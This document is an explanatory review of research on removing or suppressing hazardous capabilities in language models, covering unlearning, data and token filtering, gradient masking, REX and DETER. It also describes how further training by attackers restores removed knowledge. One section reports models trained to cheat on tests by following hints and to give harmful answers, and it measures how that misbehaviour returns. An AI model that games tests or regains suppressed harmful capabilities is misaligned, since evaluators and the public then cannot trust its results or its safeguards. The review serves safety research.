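Developers can make a harmful capability much harder to recover, but nobody has shown that they can remove one completely from a leading model. Keeping a subject out of the training data works better than deleting it from the trained model, because deleted knowledge often returns after a little further training. But a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt, and anyone with the weights and enough suitable text can teach it the subject.

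### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge but keeps its other abilities. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make unwanted text less probable, but it often damages unrelated abilities that depend on the same weights. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) instead pushes the model's internal vectors for unwanted text toward a random vector, while holding its vectors for other text in place.

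Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that such methods typically mask a capability and leave the calculations behind it largely intact. They cite evidence that much of RMU's effect comes from noise added to the model's calculations when a harmful subject comes up. The knowledge may still be there, and further training only has to remove the noise. In several experiments, training on a few examples about the subject brought the knowledge back, and in others, training on harmless text about unrelated subjects was enough.

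Barez and colleagues consider unlearning most practical for privacy, where the target is a set of identifiable records. A capability is harder to define as a target because a model that has unlearned how to exploit a security flaw might work out the method again from basic programming knowledge.

### Suppressing a behaviour durably

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to keep misbehavior suppressed even after further training. They first trained two kinds of misbehaving models. One kind cheated on multiple-choice questions by following hints to wrong answers. The other, trained on insecure code, gave harmful answers to many kinds of ordinary questions.

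Their method, PEARL, builds on Qi and colleagues' idea of training a model to recover from a bad start. The researchers collected answers from the misbehaving model, cut them off at random points and had the model continue. Reinforcement learning then rewarded continuations that returned to good behaviour. These are the cheating rates for gpt-oss-20b, which cheated on 70.3% of the questions before suppression:

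| Suppression method | Straight after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Even 21.8% is below the 26.1% of the original model, which sometimes followed the hints without any training to cheat. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, supervised examples held up better than PEARL after 2,000 examples of cheating. Gradient ascent cut Qwen's cheating to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, so it had mostly stopped giving usable answers.

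PEARL's advantage was larger for the model trained on insecure code. PEARL reduced harmful answers from 29.5% to 1.0%, and the rate stayed below 2% after 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With supervised examples instead of PEARL, the rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%.

These experiments concern what a model tends to do rather than what it knows. Any model that can answer a multiple-choice question can also choose the wrong option, so there was nothing to delete. He et al. did not test whether PEARL makes dangerous facts harder to recover.

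### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology. They had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological weapons, then used a program to search the training data for these terms. About 92% of the training documents contained too few to need a closer look. A small classifier could check the rest and return the harmless ones to the training data. This two-stage process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

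The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final stage. The weak filter used the classifier in the final stage only, where it removed 5.0% of the data.

To measure the result, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they kept 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

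On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, which was the aim, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

The largest difference appeared when the researchers trained the models on the missing subject, using 305 million tokens of relevant biology text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the post-training safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores.

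The protection is modest in absolute terms, since each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text may be the real obstacle, because the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous text would be harder to obtain.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. Filtered models did well on a test of 1,000 questions when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Circuit breaking blocked this use of supplied information, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination of them withstood further training and supplied information used together. A model with a search tool could find such text itself, although a user could run the same search without the model.

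Filtering also seems to do little against bad tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project that had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

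### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents can't remove a dangerous sentence without also removing the harmless text around it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and became slightly worse at biology.

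Filtering a subject out of the training data could weaken refusal if a model needs to know the subject to refuse questions about it. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests more often. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

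### Confining knowledge to removable weights

All filters make labelling errors. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Their alternative, selective gradient masking, trains the model on the unwanted subject but confines what the model learns about it to weights that the developer later deletes.

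In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Training then depended on the label of each article:

- An article labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights.
- For some of the articles labelled as other subjects, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
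- The remaining articles train the whole model in the usual way.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. Under selective gradient masking, a missed article still mostly changes the weights reserved for biology, because the model already relies on them for that subject. Deleting those weights then removes most of what the model learned from the article.

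The researchers measured this effect in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the share that leaked into the remaining weights was

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

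The share would be 100% with a filter that missed the same text. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than either of two filters. It also preserved more knowledge of chemistry, medicine and environmental science than the stricter filter, which had also excluded those subjects. It needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

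Selective gradient masking has to be in place from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. Each layer of such a model has many subnetworks ("experts") and sends each token to a few of them. The paper's method, REX, adds new experts, trains only these on hazardous text, and trains the original experts on general text. The developer deletes the new experts before release and uses a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

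REX reduced Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 32.4%, and 250 million tokens of standard further training raised the score to only 42.8%. With RMU alone, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

This comparison probably overstates how well REX resists further training. In the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, the developer restores the removable experts before the further training and deletes them again afterwards. Hazardous knowledge that returns during training can therefore collect in experts that the public never receives. An outsider would have to retrain the public version without those experts, and the 42.8% does not measure how well that version would resist.

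### Training against the excluded data

Filtering leaves a developer with a pile of unused documents on the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used them to make the subject harder to learn later. They again chose medicine, and removed the most medical documents from a collection of web text until they had excluded 20% of its tokens. They trained on the rest, and after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the excluded text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

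$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{kept}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta'\,\nabla L_{\text{excluded}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L$ is its prediction error on each kind of text, and $\eta$ and $\eta'$ set the sizes of the steps. Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model. Here the ordinary steps in between keep supporting useful predictions, which may be why general performance hardly suffered.

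The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens and the DETER model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, the DETER model needed only 3 times as many.

However, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training. By the end of a longer attack, DETER's advantage over token filtering on medical questions had disappeared. Glarou and Jaggi also trained only one model for each setting, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

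### Comparing the cost of relearning

The ratio in the previous section compares the amount of training needed to relearn a subject with the amount needed to learn it for the first time. A model trained on thoroughly filtered data is the closest available substitute for one that never learned the subject, so the table divides each method's token count by that of the most thoroughly filtered model in the same study.

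| Study and largest model | Method | Relative cost of relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | RMU | 0.14 |
| | Weaker document filter | 0.92 |
| | Selective gradient masking | 1.0 |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | RMU | 0.08 |
| | Document filter | 0.12 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | Document filter | 0.46 |
| | Document filter, then RMU | 0.68 |
| | DETER | 9.4 |

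Models treated with RMU alone relearned the subject with about a seventh to a thirteenth of the training that strictly filtered models needed, so most of their knowledge had evidently survived. Models trained with selective gradient masking needed as much training as the strictly filtered ones, as expected if the method had removed the knowledge.

DETER's ratio is far above 1, so a model that had barely seen medicine would learn it faster than the DETER model does. Missing knowledge alone can't explain the difference, so training must also have made medicine harder to learn, which could hide knowledge that is still there. A high ratio therefore shows that recovery takes a lot of training, but doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

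The token counts are not comparable between studies because the subjects, texts and training settings all differed. Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens to restore biology to a strictly filtered model, almost a thousand times what Glarou and Jaggi needed to restore medicine to a larger one. Glarou and Jaggi also had a model trained on web pages predict medical papers, so some of its quick improvement probably came from learning how such papers are written.

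A model can also fail to relearn when unlearning has not worked as intended. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing because they had lost almost nothing. Three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that unlearning had ruined regained at most 1.2 percentage points. A tester therefore has to check that the model lost the subject and kept its other abilities before drawing conclusions from how hard the subject is to relearn.

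The measure also requires an unfiltered model to set the target, and outsiders often don't have one. Researchers improved some dual-use capabilities of Evo 2, a model of DNA, by training it on viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training data. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter.

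### Legitimate uses of the missing knowledge

A model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses is less useful to people who develop vaccines. Removing knowledge can also weaken other protections. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to notice them in new code.

With selective gradient masking or REX, the developer can keep two versions of the model, giving the complete one to vetted users and releasing the one with the deletions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could instead retrain a filtered model on the missing subject, which they expect to be fairly cheap for the developer but expensive for an attacker. That difference depends on the attacker having less data and computing power, and a government might have plenty of both. A hosted service could also leave the model filtered and let trusted users consult a database of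 restricted documents, since the model can use information in its prompt.

Keeping a complete version has its own risk, because anyone who steals it gets the capability without any relearning.

### Larger and more capable models

A sufficiently capable model might work out information that its developers filtered out of its training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but the model picked up some basic French from phrases scattered among them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved.

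Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they suspect that the trend could reverse. A much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that the filter missed or a search tool supplied. They argue that filtering would still help, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, which would give monitoring software more to detect. This argument is reasonable for hosted models but doesn't apply to downloaded ones.

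The experiments can't settle the question, because most of the models were far smaller than the leading ones and the effects of size conflict. As models grew, leakage fell in selective gradient masking and DETER's advantage over filtering increased, but filtered models needed a smaller share of their original training to relearn medicine. Most of the studies used harmless topics, and even WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a dangerous project.

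Some leading developers filter their training data for harmful content. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these developers' public statements and found no precise details of what each company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.
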